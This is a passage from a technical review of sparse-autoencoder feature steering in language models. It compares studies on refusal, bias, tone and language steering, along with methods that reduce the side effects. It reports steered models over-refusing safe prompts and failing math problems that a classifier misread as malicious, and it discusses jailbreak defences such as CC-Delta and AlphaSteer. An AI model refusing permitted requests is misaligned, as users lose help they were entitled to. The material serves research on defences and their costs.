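Two features changed refusals by the same amount, but one lowered the GSM8K score by about 2 points and the other by 40. MMLU scores were almost equal with either feature, so someone comparing only refusals and MMLU would have had no reason to prefer the first.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic got a more favourable result in October 2024, with a larger model and less demanding tests. It picked 29 features from the dictionary of 34 million, choosing most of them by their labels. The features covered subjects such as gender roles, racism, abortion, political neutrality and disability. Anthropic added each feature's direction to the residual stream at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and tested general capability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

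At steering strengths between −5 and 5, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly close to its normal level for all 29 features. Outside that range it fell sharply. PubMedQA accuracy followed a similar pattern. Anthropic was surprised that such different features shared the same limit. The limit may depend on the size of the change to the model's activations and little on its direction. But Anthropic tested only nine strengths, so the features could have quite different limits that the test couldn't detect. The accuracy figures are also noisy, because Anthropic estimated them from ten sampled answers to each question.

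Within the safe range, steering could greatly change the opinions the model expressed, with little loss on MMLU. On multiple-choice questions about abortion, raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Steering with a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered that share by 47 points. But the model only had to choose a different option, which probably takes much weaker steering than making it write differently for several paragraphs.

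Steering also changed answers on subjects that the features were not supposed to affect, at strengths where the capability tests showed little damage. At steering strengths between −5 and 5, a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't especially active in text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised them by only 3.9%.

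These side effects may come partly from associations in the model itself. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) reports an experiment in which Anthropic used prompts instead of steering. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 51.5% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion, and 16.3% when told that it generally supported abortion rights. Steering therefore can't have created this link between views on abortion and immigration. The pattern wasn't consistent, though, since Claude chose anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time when told that it *strongly* supported abortion rights.

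In the appendix, Anthropic also steered the gender feature while asking the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and then explained that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At 12, it talked about getting more men into elementary teaching and didn't mention the nurse. The answer at 5 is fluent and factually sound, so neither a coherence score nor MMLU would register a problem, but it works against the aim of anyone who turned the feature up to reduce gender bias.

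Two features worked much better. Raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% with no loss of accuracy on BBQ, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered bias in all nine of BBQ's categories but slightly reduced accuracy. Labels still didn't reliably predict a feature's effects, since a third feature, for *political* neutrality, increased anti-immigration answers by 24%.

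Anthropic tested 29 features out of millions and used only multiple-choice questions. It didn't test mathematics with written working, the ability that declined most in Llama 3.1 8B. It steered the model while it processed the user's question as well as while it answered, so some of the effects could come from a distorted reading of the question.

### Fourteen behaviours on the same questions

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a commercial product from Goodfire. Given a short description of a behaviour, such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises a target activation for each feature. The researchers used its default settings on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 14 behaviours, using the same 171 MMLU questions for each behaviour. The models had to reason in writing before they answered,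 and a judge rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
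| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

In Sprejer and colleagues' comparison with prompting, Auto Steer loses 20 and 13 points. Compared with the unsteered model, it loses 18 and 12. All four losses are far larger than the sampling error.

The averages hide a wide spread. On the 8B model, Auto Steer left accuracy within a few points of normal for some behaviours and reduced it to the level of guessing for another:

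| Behaviour | Accuracy with Auto Steer, 8B |
|---|---|
| Persuasive | 61.4% |
| Concise | 60.8% |
| Diplomatic | 60.8% |
| Emotional | 33.3% |
| Humorous | 32.2% |
| Educational | 24.7% |

Sprejer and colleagues point out that answers to exam questions are already fairly diplomatic, so steering has little left to change. The answers are almost never funny or emotional, so making them so would require a larger change, which would do more harm. But this doesn't obviously explain the worst result, where steering towards an educational tone reduced the model to guessing, because that tone should suit an exam question better than a humorous one. Auto Steer uses different features and strengths for each behaviour, and those for the educational tone may have been poorly chosen.

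The 70B model did better than the 8B model on average, but not on every behaviour. Steering it to be motivational cut its accuracy to 36.3%, less than half its normal score. Without that behaviour, its average under Auto Steer would have been about 76%. The "educational" setting, which severely reduced the 8B model's accuracy, left the 70B model at 62.0%.

Results from combining a prompt with Auto Steer show that the behaviour itself doesn't account for all of the loss of accuracy. On the 8B model, the combination produced more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone, and accuracy was 7 points higher. With the educational setting, accuracy doubled to 50.9%. One explanation is that the prompt moves the model towards the behaviour in its usual way, so the same steering is more compatible with what the model is already doing. On the 70B model, however, adding a prompt reduced the behaviour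 score, perhaps because the judge's ratings were noisy.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength for each behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that lowering the clamp slightly in Llama 3.1 8B could restore most of the lost mathematical performance, so Auto Steer might look much better at a lower setting. The test does show what a customer who kept the defaults would have got.

### Changing the language of the answer

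Language is a good test of whether steering can leave ability intact, because a correct answer in English should also be correct in German. To find features that respond to one language, Zwirner and colleagues ran 1,000 sentences, each in six languages, through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation on the other five languages from its typical activation on the target language. They kept the three features with the largest difference in each layer.

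They set the steering strength to this same difference. If a feature was typically 6 units more active in German than in the other languages, they added 6 times its decoder direction. This pushes the model about as far along the feature as a real change of language would, which is a much smaller change than clamping the feature at several times its maximum.

In the first test, the models had to translate 100 English sentences, but the prompt didn't name the target language, so steering had to supply it. For comparison, Zwirner and colleagues also ran the models without steering and named the language in the prompt. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference translation. The table shows the average scores across German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese.

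| Model | Right language, prompted | Right language, steered | BLEU, prompted | BLEU, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 96% | 30.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 91% | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 91% | 30.7 | 14.8 |

The steered models nearly always wrote in the right language, but their BLEU scores were less than half as high, mainly because they kept writing after they had translated the sentence. They made up another English sentence and translated that, or repeated "2.2.2.2." until the output ran out. If a perfect translation takes up the first quarter of the text and the rest is irrelevant, only about a quarter of the word sequences match, and the BLEU score falls from 100 to about 25.

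Zwirner and colleagues therefore think that the translations were largely correct. Their examples mostly support this, but a steered German translation begins with "Auf Montag" instead of "Am Montag", and a Chinese one garbles the end of a sentence about an airport closing. Failing to stop also makes the model less useful, even if its command of the language is intact.

The second test better separated language from knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. GPT-4 judged whether the answer was right. Each language had 100 questions.

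| Language | Method | Answers in the right language | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of those in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
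| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Steering made the model far more likely to answer in Spanish or Chinese. Among answers in the right language, the steered model was 4 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the prompted model. These differences are too uncertain to show that steering reduced accuracy. In Chinese, for example, the prompted model gave only 20 usable answers, so its 65% accuracy has a margin of error of about ±21 points. Those 20 answers may also have been to easier questions.

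Zwirner and colleagues report no score for the model answering the same questions in English, with neither steering nor a language instruction. The test therefore compares two ways of changing the language, but doesn't measure how much either one reduces performance. They also chose the best feature for each language using the same translation results they report, which probably inflates steering's translation scores.

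Steering strength mattered less here than in the refusal study. At half the usual strength, the models often stayed in the wrong language and BLEU fell sharply. At one and a half times the usual strength, they used the right language more often and BLEU rose slightly. Zwirner and colleagues expect that stronger steering would eventually do harm, but they didn't test at what strength.

### Why the losses differ so much

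The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the loss.

| Study and model | Strength | Layer | How the features were chosen | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini | Clamp of 12 | Sixth | By effect on refusals | 33 points on MMLU, 47 on GSM8K |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Clamp of 2.0, feature 28305 | Sixth | By effect on refusals | 5 points on MMLU, 2 on GSM8K |
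| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | −5 to 5 | Middle | Mostly by label | Little on MMLU or PubMedQA |
| Sprejer and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer's default | Not reported | By contrasting examples | 18 points on MMLU |
| Zwirner and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural difference between languages | Best results mostly in late layers | By activity, then by effect | Run-on text; no clear loss on questions |

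The choice of feature matters. The two Llama refusal features had the same effect on refusals but very different effects on mathematics, with the model, layer and tests held constant. O'Brien and colleagues chose both features by their effect on the target behavior, which didn't prevent this difference. Choosing features by their activity is no safer. When Ma and colleagues steered supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B, two of the features pushed a science score below chance.

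Strength matters just as clearly within a single feature, but the strengths in the table are on different scales. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the decoder directions in a Llama Scope dictionary and found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14, so even within one dictionary, the same multiplier pushes the model's activations almost two and a half times as far for some features as for others.

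The strength at which steering starts to do harm also depends on the behaviour. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) used steering to control which of seven kinds of question Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a given topic. With strong enough steering, four of the seven kinds each appeared more than 90% of the time when targeted. But fluency began to fall at lower strengths for questions about causes or evidence than for, say, questions about alternatives. Morise didn't run capability benchmarks, so harm to other tasks could begin at even lower strengths.

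A large visible change to a model's output doesn't necessarily cause a large loss of accuracy. Switching from English to Spanish changes nearly every word of an answer, yet it did no clear harm to Llama's accuracy, while a change of tone lowered accuracy by 18 points in the same family of models. Models trained on many languages already need to express the same answer in each of them, but few have had to learn to answer chemistry problems humorously. The best language features were also in late layers, where steering has less computation left to disturb.

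Steering at an early layer might explain much of the damage in Phi-3 Mini. O'Brien and colleagues steered at the sixth of 32 layers, and Ronge and colleagues had the impression that steering early layers makes output chaotic. But the mild losses at low clamps in Llama also came from steering at the sixth layer. Zwirner and colleagues compared layers, but each layer has its own SAE and features, so their results mix the effect of the layer with the effect of the feature. Separating the two would require adding the same direction at several layers, at the same fraction of each layer's typical norm, and repeating the benchmarks.

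None of the four studies reports benchmark scores for steering with a random vector of the same length, so it's unclear how much of the harm would have occurred with steering of that size in any direction. The philosophy feature comes closest to such a control, but it is an SAE feature that O'Brien and colleagues found in a refusal.

The effect of model size is similarly unclear. The 70B Llama lost fewer points than the 8B one, but Auto Steer also changed its behaviour less. The 8B model lost about 32 points of accuracy for each point gained in behaviour score, and the 70B model lost about 25. This ratio is crude because losses don't grow in proportion to steering strength, but it suggests that lighter steering accounts for some of the larger model's advantage. The two models also come from different Llama releases and have different SAEs.

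## Methods that reduce the side effects

The simplest ways to limit side effects are to choose a feature with a strong effect on the output, exclude features whose statistics predict unintended changes, and steer no harder than necessary. All three still add one decoder direction at every token. Other methods change this procedure by building a better steering vector, retraining the dictionary, or steering only on some prompts.

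### Aiming at measured effects

Steering with a feature's decoder direction may not produce the thing the feature detects. When Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature that is active on months following a day, as in "1st of January", the model wrote the digits of years. Their remedy, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), is meant to correct such mismatches and to reduce unwanted changes in other features. It uses the SAE to measure what steering does to the text, then works backwards to a vector:

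1. Collect many steering vectors. Chalnev and colleagues used 50,000 decoder directions from a larger dictionary for the same layer. They scaled each one until it raised the model's loss by 0.5, so that all of them disturbed the model about equally.
2. Generate text with and without each vector, run both sets of text back through the model, and record the change in every feature's average activation.
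3. Fit a linear map from vectors to changes, $\hat{y} = xM + b$. Here x is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, M has one column per feature, and b is the change that the map predicts whatever the vector.
4. To target feature j, calculate the following vector and rescale it to length 1:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on the target. The second is the direction that would strengthen the changes in b, which are mostly in a few features that are active on a large share of tokens. Subtracting the second term counteracts the changes that steering tends to cause in general.

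The formula has no term for the effect on each of the other features. Instead, the scaling in the first step limits side effects. Suppose two directions raise the target equally per unit of length, but one reaches the loss limit at a strength of 40 and the other at 80. The second has twice the recorded effect, and since the fit treats both vectors as having length 1, it favours the direction that raises the loss less. Chalnev and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of using the pseudoinverse of M to solve for a vector that changes only the target, but it did much worse.

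They tested the methods on nine topics, such as weddings, London and anger, by having the model continue the words "I think" for 32 tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation for the topic and for coherence. They scaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a score. The table shows each method's average score at its best strength for each topic.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
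|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Vector from contrasting examples | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.120 | Not reported |

SAE-TS beat plain feature steering on every topic in the smaller model and on eight of nine in the larger one. Part of the gap between the smaller model's averages comes from London, where plain feature steering scored 0.006 and SAE-TS scored 0.538. Without London, the averages are 0.144 for plain feature steering and 0.338 for SAE-TS.

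Part of the improvement may come from how the judge scores text. Steering with SAE-TS at moderate strength raised coherence from the unsteered model's 0.64 to about 0.71, and the subtracted term alone had a similar effect. That term also filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may have given higher scores to text containing them. They describe coherence as a check on general capabilities, but the judge's instructions cover only coherence and grammar. They ran no knowledge or mathematics benchmarks, so SAE-TS might not reduce the losses seen in refusal steering.

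### Keeping only the relevant features

A vector built from contrasting examples includes every difference between the two sets of texts, relevant or not. An SAE can help to remove the irrelevant part, by splitting the difference into features and keeping only some of them. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, do this with labelled examples. They rank features by how well their activations separate the two classes and keep the top 128. They then train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the data and average the weights to find a smaller set. Finally, they optimise a vector that is zero everywhere outside this set. With z′ for the steered activations and μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average activations of the two classes, they minimise

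$$\lVert z' - \mu^{+} \rVert^2 - \lVert z' - \mu^{-} \rVert^2 + L_{\text{LM}} + \beta \lVert v \rVert_1$$

The first two terms pull the activations towards the desired class and away from the other. $L_{\text{LM}}$ penalises badly written text, and the last term keeps the vector v sparse.

On Llama 3.1 8B, this method changed 63.2% of outputs from negative to positive sentiment, compared with 45.6% for a contrastive vector. The vocabulary of the text became slightly more varied. Without the language-modelling term, only 28.6% of outputs changed as intended, and the share of outputs that were incoherent, repetitive or off-task rose from 13.3% to 43.3%.

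The protection weakened when He and colleagues took vectors trained on one dataset and applied them to another, as the table shows. The truthfulness vector steers *towards* false answers, so a false answer counts as a success.

| New dataset | Steering | Intended change | Original trait kept | Disordered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | No | 20.2% | 63.1% | 16.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 37.8% | 33.5% | 28.7% |
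| TruthfulQA | No | 32.4% | 57.8% | 9.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 48.9% | 9.8% | 41.3% |

He and colleagues conclude from the TruthfulQA result that the direction generalises strongly. But truthful answers fell by 48 points, of which only about 16 became fluent falsehoods and the other 32 became disordered text. They report no tests of unrelated knowledge or mathematics in their main results. Restricting the direction to a few SAE features evidently doesn't guarantee good text, and here the penalty for bad text worked best on data like the training set.

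Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) measured capability in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. Their method, CC-Delta, defends against jailbreaks by comparing the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak template around it. They compare only the words of the request, which excludes most of the template's own content. They keep the features that shift consistently across about 2,000 such pairs and steer those features back by their average shift.

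Adding the reconstruction error back reduces the operation to adding one fixed vector, so the model can run without the SAE. The SAE is used to choose which parts of the difference to discard.

Assogba and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, fluency and IFEval, a test of following instructions. They compared methods at the safest setting that kept the drop in each measure within a set limit. In four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, CC-Delta greatly improved safety with almost no change in MMLU scores. It preserved the three measures better than an unfiltered contrastive vector in 11 of 12 comparisons, and equally well in the other.

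IFEval scores, however, fell roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model elaborate instructions, so a model that resists them may also become worse at following legitimate ones. If so, some of this loss occurs because the two behaviours are entangled in the model itself, and a cleaner vector wouldn't remove it. CC-Delta also often needed tens or hundreds of features for an effective defence, whereas the original idea was to turn up just one. Assogba and colleagues did not include mathematics with written working in their utility measures.

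### A budget for unwanted change

Morise, whose work on steering a model towards different kinds of question came up earlier, treats the choice of features as an optimisation problem. He describes each set of texts by how often every SAE feature is active in it. If feature i is active with probability p in one set and q in the other, the divergence between them is

$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

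where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. This measures how much the feature reveals about which set a text came from. A feature that is active 80% of the time in one set and 20% in the other contributes 0.28 bits, and one that is equally common in both contributes nothing.

The algorithm builds a vector that makes the model's activations resemble those on the target texts. It adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that would most reduce the total divergence and recalculating the strengths of those already chosen. To predict a feature's effect, it decodes the change into the residual stream and encodes the result again with the same SAE, so the prediction includes any other features that the change would activate because their directions overlap. The algorithm also estimates how far each candidate would move the model's activations from those on a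 set of reference texts, and skips any candidate that exceeds a fixed limit.

The budget is a limited safeguard. It applies to each new feature separately, not to the finished vector, and Morise found that a smaller budget didn't always preserve fluency better. In the question-writing experiment, the reference texts were also questions of the same seven kinds, so the budget could discourage drift away from writing questions but didn't measure effects on arithmetic or factual recall.

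Morise compared his method on Gemma 2 9B with an earlier one that ranks features by their difference in activation. For each kind of question, he took each method's best result among settings that scored at least 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and format. At layer 31, the model steered with his method wrote the intended kind of question 95% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the earlier method. Most of that gap comes from questions about scope, where the rates were 92.5% and 59.5%. At layer 20, both methods averaged about 86%. Morise's method was also tried with two budgets, which gave it more chances to get a good score. He ran no capability benchmarks.

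### Training a feature for the concept

All of these methods depend on a dictionary that may have split the concept or absorbed part of it into other features. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, instead reserve one feature for the concept during training. Their SAE minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} + \text{CE}\big(\text{sigmoid}(h_0),\, y\big)$$

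The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, $h_0$ is the value of the reserved feature before the activation function, y is a label such as the toxicity of the text, and CE (cross-entropy) is large when $h_0$ predicts y poorly. The second term trains the reserved feature to detect the concept, while the rest of the dictionary learns as usual. To steer the model, Härle and colleagues multiply $h_0$ by a chosen factor.

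One study trained an SAE on the output of a late MLP layer in Llama 3 8B. Steering away from toxicity lowered the toxicity of the model's continuations by about 15% on average, and by up to 30% after highly toxic prompts. Scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU and TriviaQA, stayed largely the same with steering factors from −100 to 100, but none of the benchmarks required the model to write out its working on mathematics problems.

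The steering location may partly explain the milder side effects, since errors in one MLP step's output do less harm than errors in the residual stream. But it can't be the whole explanation, because steering with an ordinary SAE trained on the same activations produced senseless text. That comparison isn't conclusive, though, since a steering factor that suits one feature may be far too large for another.

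SCAR also loses the main attraction of SAEs, finding features without labels. Steering a new concept requires labelled text and a newly trained SAE. Härle and colleagues left open whether one SAE could hold several reserved features.

### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering applies the same vector less often. In an appendix to their refusal study, O'Brien and colleagues first used a separate classifier, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, to check whether each prompt was unsafe. If the classifier labeled it unsafe, they clamped feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini at 12, as in their main experiments. Otherwise they ran Phi-3 Mini without the SAE.

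| Measure | Never steer | Always steer | Steer if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

Conditional steering kept almost three quarters of the gain in refusals and avoided nearly all the losses. If the classifier flags a share f of harmless prompts at random, accuracy on them is

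$$A = (1-f)\,A_{\text{never}} + f\,A_{\text{always}}$$

Suppose a method that steers the model only on flagged prompts wrongly flags 5% of 1,000 GSM8K problems. The model solves about 784 of the 950 unflagged problems, the same as without steering. It solves about 18 of the 50 flagged problems instead of 41, so overall accuracy falls from 82.5% to 80.2%.

That small average loss is concentrated on 50 people, each of whom gets a model that has lost more than half its ability to do school mathematics. The classifier reduces the number of prompts affected, but the intervention is as harmful as before on each prompt it reaches. By the same formula, the 2.6-point fall on MMLU implies that the classifier flagged about 8% of the questions. This is a rough estimate, since GSM8K scores rose by a similar amount, probably by chance.

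False alarms are also unlikely to be random. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) tested an earlier conditional method called CAST, which steers when a prompt's activations resemble those of malicious prompts. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 90% of the safe but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, only 2 points fewer than without it. But it scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks, as did Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Sheng and colleagues think CAST misclassified the problems as malicious, which made the models refuse them. XSTest alone would not have revealed this failure, which a different threshold might have avoided.

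The classifier can also miss unsafe prompts, which then get no extra protection. This explains why the refusal rate on unsafe prompts was 10 points lower with conditional steering than with constant steering. O'Brien and colleagues point out that attackers can also fool such classifiers.

Steering only flagged prompts suits refusal, because a correctly flagged prompt should be refused, and the model can refuse even if steering has made it worse at arithmetic. The method is less suited to a funny physics tutor, which has to be funny and get the physics right in the same answer, so steering can't be turned off for the prompts that need accurate physics.

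#### Using the feature as its own trigger

A feature's activation could in principle replace the separate classifier. Suppressing a feature already works this way, since there is nothing to subtract where it is inactive. *Sam Marks's Shortform* discusses a case in which Tilde Research used SAE features to detect when a model was about to write regular expressions (text-matching patterns) and steer it away from them. Marks had expected more side effects. One likely reason there were fewer is that Tilde steered the model only where the features were active. Marks wanted independent confirmation of several of the claims, including that simple prompt changes couldn't solve the problem.

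Amplifying a feature in proportion to its own activity went much worse. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini instead of clamping it:

| Multiplier | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 21.6% | 68.8% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| 250 | 88.5% | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| 500 | 91.5% | 74.0% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the feature's value made the model refuse far more safe prompts but hardly any more unsafe ones. Its MMLU score was 1.8%, far below chance, so it had mostly stopped giving valid answers. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the feature is weakly active on ordinary benchmark questions. But they multiplied its value before the TopK step, which normally sets weak values to zero, and so removed the threshold that would have made the feature a usable trigger. Multiplying only the values that survive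 TopK might do less harm.

### Leaving ordinary activity unchanged

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, replaces the yes-or-no decision with a calculation that should give almost no push on ordinary prompts. It doesn't use an SAE. Its refusal direction r is the difference between average activations on refused and answered prompts, though the same construction could in principle use a feature's decoder direction. In place of a constant vector, it adds a transformation of the model's current activation h:

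$$h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde{\Delta} P h$$

The matrix P removes everything that ordinary prompts use, and the matrix Δ̃ turns whatever is left into a push towards refusal.

1. Record the activation at the last token of many harmless prompts.
2. Find the directions along which these activations have almost no strength. They form an approximate null space, and P keeps only the part of h that lies within it.
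3. Choose Δ̃ by regularised least squares, so that $\tilde{\Delta} P h$ comes out close to r on malicious prompts.

For example, suppose the activations have three dimensions and the sampled harmless prompts use only the first two. P then keeps the third number and sets the others to zero. A harmless prompt at (5, −2, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0) and gets no push. A malicious prompt at (2, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), which Δ̃ converts into r, the full push. But a harmless prompt of a kind missing from the sample, at (4, 1, 0.5), becomes (0, 0, 0.5) and gets a sixth of the full push.

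The protection therefore depends on how well the sample covers the prompts that people later send. It is only approximate even for the sample, because a large and varied set of prompts has some activity in every direction, and Sheng and colleagues have to treat the directions with the least activity as if they had none.

The AlphaSteer paper tested its method on seven kinds of jailbreak and four utility benchmarks, and compared it with adding r to every prompt. The table shows three of the benchmarks, including MATH500, a set of competition problems.

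| Model | Steering | Attacks blocked | Safe XSTest requests answered | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48% | 92% | 45% | 81% |
| | Constant r | 100% | 4% | 37% | 65% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 21% | 97% | 67% | 96% |
| | Constant r | 100% | 72% | 2% | 1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25% | 82% | 44% | 79% |
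| | Constant r | 99% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 43% | 79% |

Constant steering left Gemma 2 9B unable to solve any of the mathematics problems, while AlphaSteer blocked almost as many attacks with no loss on GSM8K. The mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that each test had about 100 problems and a margin of error of several points either way, but most differences from constant steering are much larger. Sheng and colleagues don't know whether the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

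*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a less favourable result for AlphaSteer. The paper adds a gate to existing steering methods. The gate is a single number at each token that sets how strongly to steer. In the paper's comparison on three models, the gated methods had better trade-offs between steering and MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer did, especially in Qwen 2.5 7B, where AlphaSteer's performance fell most. Sheng and colleagues' main experiments with AlphaSteer did not include MMLU.

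### Comparing the remedies

Only conditional steering and AlphaSteer can be compared on a common scale, because each team also tested its intervention on every prompt. The table shows how much of the safety gain from this constant steering each method kept, and how much of the harm it avoided.

| Remedy and model | Safety gain kept | Loss on GSM8K avoided | Extra refusals of safe XSTest requests avoided |
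|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering, Phi-3 Mini | 73% | All | 98% |
| AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | All | 99% |
| AlphaSteer, Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 99% | 94% |
| AlphaSteer, Gemma 2 9B | 98% | All | 96% |

The first column is the least comparable, since the two teams used different sets of unsafe prompts. The percentages also depend on how harmful constant steering was, and both teams compared their remedy with very strong steering. The low clamp values that O'Brien and colleagues tried in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that weaker steering on every prompt might have kept much of the safety gain with milder side effects.

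SCAR and CC-Delta fit only partly on this scale because neither team reported GSM8K scores. Both methods left MMLU nearly unchanged, but in Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K collapsed at a clamp value where MMLU fell much less. Assogba and colleagues also did not include refusals of harmless requests in their utility measures, and MMLU can miss these refusals.

SAE-TS, SAE-SSV and Morise's method can't be placed on the scale because their tests measure text quality, each in a different way. These methods could also be used for a tone or subject that should appear in every answer, where steering only on some prompts doesn't help.

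## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering directions

A developer who wants a model to talk about baseball can prompt it to, fine-tune it on examples, or use a steering vector that didn't come from an SAE. An SAE feature is only worth using for control if it offers something these methods lack, and SAE features did badly in the best-known comparison with them.

### How AxBench grades steering

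*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on open-ended writing across a wide range of concepts. It takes the concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that incorporate the concept, and the unsteered model writes 72 ordinary answers. Methods that need labelled examples train on these 144 answers. SAE steering does not need these examples, because it uses the feature whose label supplied the concept.

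The steered model then answers ten general instructions per concept at a range of steering strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength, and the other five are used to score the model at that strength. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relating to the instruction and for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

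Suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction is to explain how to boil an egg. One answer describes the method in clumsy English, leaves out a step and compares the timer to an umpire. The judge gives it 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scores

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1}} = 1.2$$

A second answer is a fluent essay on baseball that never mentions eggs. Its ratings are 2, 0 and 2, so it scores zero, although the ordinary average of the ratings is 1.33 for both answers. A perfect explanation that never mentions baseball also scores zero.

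A low average can therefore come from a few decent answers among many failures. If one answer in six scored 1.2 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.20, which is about the average for SAE steering.

### The original results

The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction, written by GPT-4o-mini, to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
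| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that both detects and produces the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes small additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts average activity on ordinary answers from average activity on concept answers | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Adds the decoder direction of the labelled feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
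| SAE, chosen with examples | Adds the feature whose activity best separates the two sets of answers | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. Using the labelled examples to pick a different SAE feature made no real difference, which fits the evidence that a feature's activity does not reliably predict its effect.

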